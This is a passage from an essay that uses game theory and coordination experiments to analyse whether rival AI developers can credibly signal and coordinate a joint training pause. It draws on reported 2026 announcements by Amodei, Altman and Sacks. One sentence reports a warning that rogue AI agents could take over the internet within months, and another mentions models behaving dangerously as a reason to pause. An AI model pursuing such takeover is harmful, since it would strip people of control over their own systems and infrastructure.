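Even the unforced pause may not be enough to persuade the rival to pause. With the payoffs used above, the rival's belief threshold is two-thirds, and 63 percent is just below it, so the rival should keep training even though it now thinks the developer is probably sincere. If the rival had started at one-third instead of 30 percent, the pause would have brought it exactly to the threshold, so a slightly better reputation for the developer could have changed the rival's decision. If pausing alone did the rival less harm, so that its threshold was one-third, even the forced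 pause would just suffice.

A developer that an incident forced to stop can still provide better evidence by staying stopped after fixing the fault. If a cautious developer would extend the pause with probability 0.8 and other developers with probability 0.2, the rival's belief that the developer is cautious rises from 36 percent to 70 percent, which is above two-thirds. This assumes that the developer chose to extend the pause and that the same incident did not force it to.

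The weak point here is the assumption that opportunists pause with probability 0.2. If a pause convinces rivals, opportunists have a reason to pause more often. If they pause with probability 0.5, the belief after an unforced pause falls from 63 percent to 41 percent.

### Small pauses before large ones

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how distrustful states might overcome this kind of imitation. In his model, two players meet twice, and the first meeting can have lower stakes than the second. Each player knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is. Kydd found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

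Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with simple payoffs. The table restates them for two developers:

| Outcome for the developer | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2 | 1 |
| It continues while the other pauses | 1 | 2 |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 |
| It pauses while the other continues | −1 | −1 |

The trustworthy developer has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and the untrustworthy one has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, and expects a trustworthy developer to pause in the first round and an untrustworthy one to continue. Let *s* be the stakes of the first round as a fraction of the stakes of the second.

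An untrustworthy developer can exploit its rival at once, which earns 0.3 × 2*s*, or 0.6*s*, on average. It can instead pause in the first round to win trust and exploit its rival in the second, which earns 0.3 × (*s* + 2) − 0.7*s*, or 0.6 − 0.4*s*. Pretending is better only if *s* is below 0.6. By the same method, a trustworthy developer earns 0.6 − 0.1*s* by pausing in the first round and 0.3*s* by continuing, so it will risk pausing as long as *s* is below 1.5. When *s* is between 0.6 and 1.5, only trustworthy developers pause in the first round, and two that see each other pause can safely pause again in the second.

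The less the two sides trust each other, the smaller the first step has to be. If each side sees a 10 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, *s* has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. The range never disappears, so Kydd argued that trustworthy states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start.

A first step can also be too small to reassure rivals. An opportunist would halt one stage of training for two weeks if its rivals responded by stopping for a year. Judged by length alone, the stakes of the first round would be about 4 percent of those of the second, far below what the model requires at either level of trust. A short pause can begin to reassure rivals, but they would be right to want a bigger sacrifice before agreeing to a long pause.

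In an experiment by Yoder and Haynes, people were harder to reassure than the model predicts. The 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, played the game for money. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so costlier signals were better evidence of trustworthiness. But when the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was only one in three, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even at the medium stakes where signals should work best. Executives have more time and better advice than students playing for a dollar, but they have far more to lose by trusting the wrong rival.

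### What a pause may reveal about the technology

A rival that sees a developer pause may learn something about AI as well as about the developer. A company that stops training because a model behaved dangerously has seen results that outsiders have not. If the rival uses similar methods, it may conclude that its own models are more dangerous than it thought.

A rival's estimate of the danger can matter more than its view of the developer's motives. In the LessWrong model from the previous section, with doom 9 times as bad as victory is good, a rival that saw a 15 percent chance of doom had to be 63 percent sure that the developer would stay stopped before it would stop too. If the pause and the incident behind it raise that estimate to 25 percent, the rival needs to be only 33 percent sure. A forced pause, which left the rival 36 percent sure in the example above, would then be enough. So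 an incident makes a pause weaker evidence of the developer's caution, but may still make rivals more likely to stop.

That effect disappears if the rival blames the incident on the developer's carelessness. The rival may also suspect the developer of exaggerating, because a developer that wants others to stop would like them to think the danger is great whether or not it is. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who wants the more demanding job whatever her ability, so an employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. A published record of what the model did is better evidence than a warning, particularly if the record embarrasses the developer.

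The same pause may also suggest that a very powerful system is within reach. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Safety researchers see this warning as a reason to slow down, but competitors and defence ministries also see it as a forecast of what the leading companies will soon be able to build.

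Suppose the rival in the last example also doubles its estimate of what a safe victory is worth in response to the pause, but doesn't change its estimate of how bad doom would be. Its threshold then rises from one-third to two-thirds, slightly above the 63 percent where it started, so the larger prize cancels the entire effect of the evidence of danger. A developer that wants its rivals to stop therefore has reason to publish what went wrong in some detail and say little about what the model can do, although the most alarming incidents tend to reveal both.

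### How observers read the announcements of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay within nine hours. Their endorsements were cheap talk, but Altman also made a potentially more costly statement when he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies being regulated) or an "election-season psyop". Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies rather than government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.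 He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". He suggested that someone had orchestrated an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the new push for reform, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks's dare was in effect a request for a costly signal, and he was right that rivals would learn more from a voluntary pause than from an essay. His inference from a refusal is much weaker. In a stag hunt, even a sincere developer won't stop alone if it doubts that its rivals will stop too, and it would ask for a law that binds everyone. Suppose a rival initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is cautious, and that cautious developers would accept such a dare with probability 0.3 and others with probability 0.2. A refusal should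 then lower the rival's estimate only to 27 percent.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) more readily accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf also objects that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". On the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, he replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them, and that evaluators without such backing would end up dependent on the industry or outmatched by it.

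Karpf adds that nobody can read the essay neutrally, since people who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership and people who don't will see salesmanship. We would expect this if sincere and cynical executives were equally likely to publish the essay, because it would then give readers no reason to change their beliefs. Karpf's own judgements fit the pattern to some extent. He credits Amodei, but not Altman, with sincerity, although Altman put off a share offering. But Karpf also thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI commercially, and if so, OpenAI may have given up less by delaying than it seemed.

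Others looked for a business motive. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an analysis EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown could head off stricter laws, and that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. It also suggests that a slowdown could give overstretched companies time to recoup their spending, and a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving.

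These suspicions are reasonable but hard to test by looking at the proposals alone. A cautious developer would also want rules that restrain its rivals, and would also benefit from them. Rivals would learn more if Anthropic backed a rule that hurt Anthropic more than anyone else.

The companies have answered that safety requires the slowdown, and they have pointed to steps of their own. Amodei's essay had partly anticipated Sacks's challenge by committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators immediately, whatever other companies did. Later in September, OpenAI said that it would resume training its most capable models only after it had added safeguards. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, a Russian business report, doubted that OpenAI was really prepared to give its competitors time and thought that it might partly be seeking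 publicity. Because OpenAI's condition concerned its own safeguards, rivals could work out roughly when it meant to start again, but not whether it would wait longer if they stopped too.

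## Why does it matter whether everyone knows that everyone knows?

When one of several developers in a race pauses, a rival that understands why must also guess what the other rivals understand. Suppose developer A halts a training run and tells B and C in separate phone calls. B believes A, and would stop training too if it expected C to do so. But B doesn't know whether A also called C, and puts the chance at 60 percent. If C would stop only if A had called it, B can be at most 60 percent sure that C will stop. With the payoffs used so far (10 for a joint pause, 8 for continuing alone, 4 for racing together and 0 for pausing alone), B would need to be at least two-thirds sure of that to pause, so it keeps training. C did get a call, but it reasons the same way about B and keeps training too.

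If A had posted the same words on its website, B and C would each have been almost certain that the other had seen them. Both might then have stopped, although neither would have learned anything more about A.

### The electronic mail game

B could write to C and ask for a reply, but the two might still be unable to act together. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that this can happen after any number of confirmations. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, illustrate the problem with two generals who must attack at the same time, and the same reasoning applies to two developers.

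Suppose A and B use the same training method, and only A can test whether it is dangerous. Before the test, both think the chance of danger is one-half. If the method is dangerous, they are in the stag hunt above, and each should pause training only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If the method is safe, each does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

When A's test finds the danger, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. Each message has a small probability *e*, say 1 percent, of being lost. Each developer then sees how many messages it has received and decides whether to pause.

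If B has received nothing, either there is no danger or the network lost A's first message. B is 99 percent sure that there is no danger, so it continues.

Now suppose A has found the danger and sent its message, but has heard nothing back. The network may have lost A's message, which happens with probability *e*. Or it may have delivered A's message and lost B's reply, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that A's own message went missing is therefore

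*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 / (2 − *e*)

If each message has a probability *e* of 1 percent of being lost, and A receives no reply, the probability that A's own message was lost is 50.25 percent. This probability is always more than one-half, because B's reply can be lost only if A's message arrived. If A's message was lost, B has heard nothing and will continue. A can therefore be at most 49.75 percent sure that B will pause, so A continues too, even though it knows that the danger is real.

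Next, suppose B received A's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. Either the network lost B's confirmation, in which case A has heard nothing and will continue, or it lost A's next message. The odds are the same as before, so B continues. The same argument applies to A after one confirmation, to B after two messages, and to every later step. At a 1 percent loss rate, 99 messages get through on average before one is lost. By then both developers know of the danger, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but neither pauses.

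A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − *e*) gets closer to one-half but never falls below it. It would help to lower the belief threshold by making it less harmful to pause alone. If pausing alone earned 3 instead of 0, each developer would need to be only one-third sure that the other would pause. A's 49.75 percent would then be enough, and the argument would fail at its second step. A could pause whenever its test found the danger, and B whenever a message arrived.

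### Would real developers get stuck like this?

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way after a long exchange of messages. The simplest reply is that the confirmations cause the problem. In a second version, Morris and Shin have the first general send one message and expect no answer. If A did the same, it would be 99 percent sure that its message had arrived, and hearing nothing back would not lower its confidence. B would know on receiving the message that A meant to pause. Both could pause, and the plan would fail only if the network lost the message, which happens 1 percent of the time.

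The developers could also avoid this problem by committing in advance to pause on the first message, whatever came afterwards. The generals in the story fail partly because each can reconsider after seeing which messages have arrived.

In Rubinstein's game, computers send the messages and the players have no say. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, study a version in which communication is voluntary and carries a payoff penalty. This version has several equilibria, including one in which a single message is enough and others in which the players exchange long strings of messages. De Jaegher (2007) explains in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* that expectations can keep players exchanging the long strings. For example, if B won't pause without a second confirmation, A has to send one.

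De Jaegher then let players confirm messages that they had never received. To deter B from sending a false confirmation, A would have to answer it as though nothing were wrong and carry on training. Sending that answer would leave A worse off than staying silent, so the threat isn't credible. Without it, the long strings of confirmations can't be sustained, and the players send at most one.

Coordination is also possible if people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. Each step of the induction rules out pausing after one more message, so a developer that reasons only five steps has no argument against pausing after a hundred messages. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, proved that if everyone's reasoning has some limit, and people mostly expect others to reason less deeply than they do, they can all coordinate after some number of messages. The result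 holds even if a few people reason without limit. Strzalecki also cites an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people coordinated at first but needed more and more messages as they replayed the game, until coordination failed. This is a little worrying for developers, who face one another repeatedly and employ people who are good at this kind of reasoning.

Uncertain timing can cause the same failure even if every message arrives. Suppose B receives A's message either at once or a day later, with equal probability, and A doesn't know which. Each developer wants to avoid even one day of pausing alone. If B plans to stop training a week after receiving the message, then a week after sending it A sees only a 50 percent chance that B has stopped. That is below two-thirds, so A waits another day. B doesn't know when A sent the message, so for the same reason it waits as many days after receiving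 it as A waits after sending it. A must therefore wait a day longer than B, and B must wait as long as A, which is impossible, so neither ever stops. Morris and Shin's version depends on the generals having no synchronised clocks. Developers share a calendar, so A can remove the problem by naming a date for the halt in its message.

### How near to common knowledge is near enough?

If coordination needed strict common knowledge, it would hardly ever happen, because there is always some chance that a rival missed the news. Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common *p*-belief in a group if each member believes it with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that all the others do too, and so on at every level. When *p* is 1, this is in effect common knowledge.

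A joint pause is possible when common *p*-belief in the danger reaches the belief threshold. Suppose both developers are sure of the danger and plan to pause exactly when it is common two-thirds-belief between them. Whenever that condition holds, each is at least two-thirds sure that the other also sees that it holds and will therefore pause. This gives each a reason to follow the plan. Both could still continue if each expected the other to, so common *p*-belief permits a joint pause but does not guarantee it.

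With a single message, the danger becomes common 99-percent-belief as soon as the message arrives. With automatic confirmations, it never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of one-half or more, however many messages arrive. Both developers may be certain through a hundred levels, but at the next level one developer's confidence drops to 49.75 percent. Being 99 percent sure at every level is therefore better for coordination than being certain at only the first hundred.

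The laboratory's confidential letters in the first section fell short of common knowledge, but they do better by this standard. If A knows that the laboratory always writes to both developers and that 99 percent of letters arrive, A can be 99 percent sure that B has one. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion for a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The letters fail mainly when A doesn't know who else the laboratory writes to.

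A low threshold makes this much easier. Morris and Shin report a result by Kajii and Morris for two players who start from the same probabilities and have a threshold below one-half. If the danger is 95 percent likely to be real and the threshold is one-third, the chance that the danger is common one-third-belief is at least 90 percent, however badly the communication system is designed. The electronic mail game shows that there is no such guarantee with a threshold of two-thirds.

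Pacing may be harder to coordinate than a pause. A developer that paces chooses a speed from a continuous range, and Morris and Shin found that common *p*-belief is no longer enough when people make such choices and want to match each other closely. Even when *p* is nearly 1, the only equilibrium in their example is a convention that does not change with circumstances. Two developers might therefore agree to cut training by half but find it much harder to follow an unwritten understanding that each will slow in proportion to the danger.

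### When each developer measures the danger for itself

So far A has known for certain whether the danger is real. In practice each developer runs its own evaluations, and the results differ somewhat. Economists call games with such slightly noisy private information "global games". Van Damme and Carlsson introduced them in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) works through an investment example that fits a training pause well.

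Let θ measure how strongly the danger favours pausing. A developer that continues gets 0. One that pauses gets θ if the other pauses too, and θ − 1 if it pauses alone. Whatever the rival does, pausing is best if θ is above 1, and continuing is best if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 1 − θ. In the worked case with a threshold of two-thirds, θ is therefore one-third, and in the case with a threshold of one-third, it is two-thirds.

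Each developer sees only its own estimate of θ, with a typical error of 0.1. A developer whose estimate is below 0 will continue. If A's estimate is 0.05, there is a 36 percent chance that B's is below 0, in which case B will continue. A can therefore be at most 64 percent sure that B will pause, but needs to be 95 percent sure, so A continues.

The same calculation rules out pausing at every estimate up to about 0.15. Once both developers have worked that out, each expects the other to continue at any estimate below 0.15. That rules out pausing up to about 0.25, then up to 0.31, and so on. Similarly, a developer whose estimate is above 1 will pause, which rules out continuing at estimates above 0.85, then above 0.75, then above 0.69. The two sequences meet at one-half. A developer whose estimate is exactly one-half thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower one, so it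 is 50 percent sure the rival will pause, which is the minimum it needs to pause itself.

Each developer therefore pauses only if its estimate is above one-half. If the estimates are very accurate, both pause only when the belief threshold is below one-half. They therefore pause in the worked case where the threshold is one-third, but not in the one where it is two-thirds. In the two-thirds case, both would be better off if both paused, and each is practically certain that the other knows this, but neither pauses.

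Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result for games with two players and two choices each. As the noise vanishes, the players must make the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric game, this is the best choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either choice, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. With payoffs of 10, 8, 0 and 4, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or continue earns 5 on average by pausing and 6 by continuing. If pausing alone earns 3 instead of 0, pausing earns 6.5 on average and is the better choice.

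The test is harder to pass with more developers if all of them must stop. With five, a developer right at the cutoff is equally likely to rank anywhere among them in how alarmed it is. The other four will all pause only if it is the least alarmed, which has a one in five chance. The belief threshold therefore has to be below 20 percent, and even the easier of the two worked cases fails.

A developer reaches the same answer if it admits it has no idea what its rival will do and chooses on that basis, so it matters little if nobody reasons through an endless series of eliminations. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on private information being accurate compared with what everybody can see.

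### What a public estimate adds

Suppose an outside laboratory publishes an estimate of θ with a typical error of 0.1, while each developer's private estimate has a typical error of only 0.03. In judging the danger, a developer should give the published estimate about 8 percent of the weight and its own estimate the rest. The published estimate nevertheless has a large effect on what the developers do.

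Under Morris and Shin's formulas, if the laboratory publishes 0.55, each developer pauses when its overall estimate is above about 0.28. If the laboratory publishes 0.45, each pauses only when its estimate is above about 0.72. This means the developers will pause at belief thresholds up to 72 percent after the first figure, but only up to 28 percent after the second. Publishing 0.55 would therefore reverse the worked case at two-thirds, which would now succeed, and publishing 0.45 would reverse the case at one-third, which would now fail. Each reversal would require the laboratory to be wrong by a little more than twice its typical error.

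The published figure has this influence because each developer uses it to judge both the danger and its rival's view of the danger. It is weak evidence about the danger but good evidence about the rival's view, since the rival has read it too. A developer that is privately quite alarmed will expect its rival to be slightly less alarmed than itself if the published figure is lower than its own estimate. It also knows that the rival is using the figure to guess its view in the same way.

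If the laboratory's typical error falls below about 0.09, then after some published figures the developers may again either all pause or all race, depending on what they expect of one another. A precise public statement makes a joint pause possible again where private information had ruled it out, but it also makes a race possible again where private information alone would have led to a pause.

### If everyone misreads the pause

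Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study the same problem when people choose an amount rather than yes or no. Each person wants to match both the true state of the world and what others do. Let *r* be the weight each person puts on matching others, and let α and β be the precision of the public and private signals. Someone who cared only about matching the true state would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it a larger weight, α/(α + (1 − *r*)β).

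Suppose the actual danger warrants a 20 percent slowdown, and the developers' private evidence points to 20 percent on average. One developer then halts training, and observers wrongly take the halt as a sign that a 50 percent slowdown is necessary. If the halt and the private evidence seem equally precise, developers who ignored one another would slow by 35 percent on average. With *r* at 0.5 they slow by 40 percent, and with *r* at 0.8 by 45 percent. They would overreact this way even if they were all perfectly rational.

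If the press treats a sincere halt in training as a publicity stunt, a rival with good private evidence that the halt is sincere may still keep training, because it expects everyone else to believe the press. A public mistake like this shifts the whole group's expectations at once, whereas private mistakes tend to cancel out across the group. If developer A phones rival B to explain why it really stopped, B still doesn't know what rival C believes, so A has to make the correction as publicly as the original announcement.

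This effect depends on developers' efforts being strategic complements, so that each has more reason to slow down when others do. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, likewise find that complements make people's choices more sensitive to public information and the overall result more volatile. If efforts are substitutes, Morris and Shin's result reverses, and people give too much weight to their private information.

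Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can leave people worse off. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their model favours transparency except in very special circumstances. Morris and Shin's own formula supports this reply, since extra public precision does harm only when private information is more than eight times as precise as public information. Their model also assumes that matching other people brings no benefit to the group as a whole. A joint pause in a stag hunt does benefit the group, which further weakens the case against openness. A developer that fears its pause will be misread therefore has reason to explain it carefully, but rarely has reason to hide it.

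### Ceremonies, advertisements and plain speech

Outside economic theory, two books explain how ordinary public events produce common knowledge. Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies work partly by letting people see that others are paying attention. He notes, for example, that people often gather in inward-facing circles, where they can all see each other's faces.

Chwe also found evidence in the price of television advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl than during smaller broadcasts. Those that pay extra tend to sell things people prefer to buy if others are buying them too, such as a new kind of computer or a brand of beer. Battery sellers have much less reason to pay extra, because buyers don't care which batteries other people use. A pause in training is more like the computer, because its value to each developer depends on who else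 joins.

In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker recalls the child who calls out that the emperor has no clothes. The onlookers can already see this, but now they all know that the others see it too. Pinker also explains why people often deliberately avoid common knowledge, using hints and euphemisms that both sides understand but either can deny. An executive who tells a rival over dinner that "we may take our time with the next model" can pass on the news without having to defend it to investors. But the rival can't be sure how seriously to take the remark, or whether anyone else has heard it.

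### Four degrees of openness

A developer that stops training can let its rivals know in several ways, and its choice affects what each rival can conclude about what the others know.

| How the pause becomes known | What a rival can conclude about other rivals | Can rivals join in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses it only after it has ended | They now know that it happened | No |
| The developer tells rivals privately while it lasts | They may or may not know | Yes, but each may fear joining alone |
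| The developer announces it publicly while it lasts | They almost certainly know, but may read it differently | Yes |
| Every rival also acknowledges it aloud | They know, and have said how they read it | Yes |

A pause that a developer discloses only after it has ended can't start a joint pause, because its rivals kept training in the belief that the developer was training too. They may still learn something about the developer from it. A developer that wanted to trick its rivals into stopping would have announced the pause at once, so a secret pause is in one respect better evidence of caution. But it is also harder to check afterwards, and a developer could later describe a routine delay as restraint.

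Private disclosure can be enough between two developers, as the single message was in the electronic mail game. With three or more, each also has to know whom else the pausing developer told. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet openly in groups but never all together. If A meets B, B meets C and C meets A, all three may know everything about the pause and still doubt one another. One call with all three would do more than several rounds of separate calls.

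Another advantage of a public announcement is that it usually reaches everyone or no one. Coles and Shorrer find in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that players may be able to coordinate when the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. If A's website is down, it is down for both B and C, so a rival that has read the notice has little reason to think the others missed it.

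A public announcement removes B's doubt about whether C knows of A's pause, but not its doubt about what C will do. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that C would stop training once it knew of the pause. If B is only 60 percent sure that C knows, the overall chance that C stops is 48 percent, and B keeps training. A public announcement raises that chance to 80 percent, which is above B's threshold of two-thirds. But if B thought C only 60 percent likely to stop once it knew, the chance would stay below the threshold even after an announcement.

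Rivals can reduce that remaining doubt if they all acknowledge the pause publicly. If C says that it believes A has stopped and that it takes the danger seriously, B has less reason to worry that C dismissed the pause as a stunt, though C may not mean what it says. C might instead reply that it doesn't intend to slow down. That would become common knowledge too, and B would lose hope of a joint pause.

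Asking for acknowledgements also changes how rivals interpret silence. B learns nothing from C's silence when nobody expects C to comment, but once every other rival has replied, that silence looks like a refusal, even if C's lawyers are just slow. If each developer then waits for the others to acknowledge its acknowledgement, they face the problem of the electronic mail game again. They would do better to hold one round of public replies by a fixed date and agree beforehand that no further replies are needed.

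## What do experiments and simulations show?

In experiments, public announcements lead far more people to act together than private messages do. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014), players chose between a modest profit they could earn alone and a larger one they could earn only if a partner chose it too. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

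In one version, each participant imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns earned the larger profit only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only when their price was high. The researchers varied how news of the price arrived. The table gives the results from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

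| What the baker knew | Share of bakers who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|
| The price, with no sign that the butcher knew it | About 10% |
| The price, and that a messenger had told the butcher too | Just under half |
| The price, from a loudspeaker that both could hear | About 90% |

Suppose a pause in training required three rivals to join, and each independently behaved like these bakers. All three would join about 73 percent of the time after a public announcement, but only about 10 percent of the time after private messages. Developers may well do worse. The baker and the butcher both knew that coordinating would benefit them both when the price was high, whereas a developer may suspect that its rival would rather race.

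The bakers might have been reacting to the loudspeaker without thinking about what the butcher knew. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly about other people's beliefs. In their second study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards, Sally and Edward, who both saw a student spill coffee. Participants then saw a sentence stating that Sally knew that Edward knew, and so on through 18 levels. Nobody can follow a sentence like that, but 89.5 percent agreed that it was justified when the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other. When each guard had seen it without seeing the other, 17.5 percent agreed.

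This fits Lewis's account, in which a public event gives people reason to believe every level of "I know that you know" without working through them. But roughly one person in six thought there was common knowledge when there was none.

### Acting on less than common knowledge

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) designed a game in which that mistake loses money. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. They do best if they meet in the canteen, almost as well if both go to their offices, and very badly if they choose differently. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office.

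A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both players are early enough for coffee. But their colleague may have arrived at 8:50, and would then think the player might have arrived at 9:00, too late for coffee. The same doubt applies to every earlier arrival time, as it does to each confirmation in the electronic mail game. The only plan that never produces a mismatch is for both to go to the office every day.

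Players started with $10 and lost money for each mismatch. A pair that always confidently chose the office would have kept $9.80 each after ten rounds. The 680 online participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 percent of pairs had any money left at the end. Two groups of Danish students, 122 people in all, did only slightly better. Participants who arrived by 8:30 were very confident that their colleague would join them in the canteen. About half of those who arrived at 8:50 still went there.

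Rubinstein was therefore right to doubt that real people would refuse to act after a long exchange of confirmations. These players acted on only a level or two of shared knowledge. Their choices were also more sensible than their losses suggest. If nearly everyone goes to the canteen at 8:30 and half do at 8:50, a player who arrives at 8:40 has about a 75 percent chance of meeting a colleague there, so going is the better bet, even though everyone would keep more money if nobody went.

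Developers could make the same mistake if they agreed privately to halt training once their models became too dangerous. Each might be confident that the other would stop, but if one model tested just above the agreed threshold and the other just below it, only one developer would pause. A mismatch hurts both players in the canteen game, whereas in a stag hunt the developer that paused would bear nearly all the harm. It therefore has more reason than the canteen players to make sure that both sides are using the same measurement.

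### Private evidence and public signals

In the global games argument, developers that each measure the danger for themselves must make the risk-dominant choice, which rules out a joint pause whenever the belief threshold is above one-half. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) by having groups choose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid out only if enough others chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the same figure for the risky payment, while in others each player saw their own slightly inaccurate figure.

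Behaviour differed only slightly between the two kinds of session. Players stayed closer to the theory's cutoff when the figures were private, and took the risk somewhat more readily when the figure was public, which brought them closer to the outcome that was best for everyone. The point at which groups switched to the risky option was about equally predictable in both cases, although economists had worried that public information would make such groups unpredictable because it allows more than one equilibrium.

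Publishing safety evaluations would therefore probably make a joint pause slightly more likely, though a pause would still be possible if they were kept private. This effect is weaker than the theory suggests. It is also much weaker than the loudspeaker's, perhaps because the players in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment always knew that everyone else had received some figure.

Even a meaningless public signal can change what people do. In a coordination game run by Fehr and Heinemann, players saw random signals that had nothing to do with their payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, players began to base their choices on them and so moved away from the risk-dominant choice. Highly correlated private signals had some of the same effect.

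A rival might therefore respond to a well-publicised halt in training only because it expected others to, even if it thought the halt revealed nothing about AI or the developer. The same goes for a rumour that a competitor is about to release a much stronger model.

### Large groups and bad habits

One careless developer could cause a disaster that harms all developers, however careful the others are. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied games with this weakest-link structure in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

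Many students started with high numbers, and about a third chose 7 in the first round. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1, and the lowest number in every group was 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, nearly all the pairs settled on 7.

The payoffs were the same for pairs and large groups, so the difference must come from what players expected. A student who raises their number by 1 gains 10 cents if everyone else has chosen a higher number, and otherwise loses 10 cents. The student should therefore raise it only if the chance that all the others are higher is at least 50 percent. That means being at least 50 percent sure of a single partner, but about 95 percent sure of each of 15 others if they choose independently.

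There are more than two frontier developers but fewer than 15, so Brandts and Cooper's *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006) is a closer match. They put students in groups of four, as employees of an imaginary firm, and had each choose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each employee lost 5 points for every hour they worked and gained 6 points for every hour worked by whoever worked least. Working ten more hours was therefore worthwhile only if there was at least an 83 percent chance that all the others would do the same. Most groups soon fell to very low effort.

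Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points. By the same calculation, the required confidence fell to 63, 50 or 36 percent. Effort rose, but a bonus of 14 points worked no better than a bonus of 8. When they later reduced the bonus, most groups that had reached a high level of effort stayed there.

The belief threshold formula does not predict this, because it implies that bigger incentives should help more. Any visible increase probably gave the four players a reason to try again together, and their success then kept them coordinating. If developers are in a similar position, a modest change in the law or in insurance costs might be enough to start a joint pause, provided they all saw it at the same time. Reversing the change later would also matter less. But a player who worked more hours than the others wasted only 50 to 200 points and could cut back in the next round,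 while a developer that loses its lead may not get it back.

### Do promises help?

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested whether messages help players coordinate in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Players could take 800 points for certain or choose a risky option that paid 1,000 if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 80 percent likely to choose it. Without messages, no pair in the later rounds reached the better outcome. When one player could first announce an intended choice, 53 percent of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91 percent did.

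The messages were not binding, so this is strong evidence that cheap talk can help. It also supports asking every rival to acknowledge a pause publicly, since the second player's message helped almost as much as the first player's. However, a player who chose the safe option got 800 points whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. The experiment therefore did not test Aumann's argument, which applies only when a player who plans to continue still wants the other to pause.

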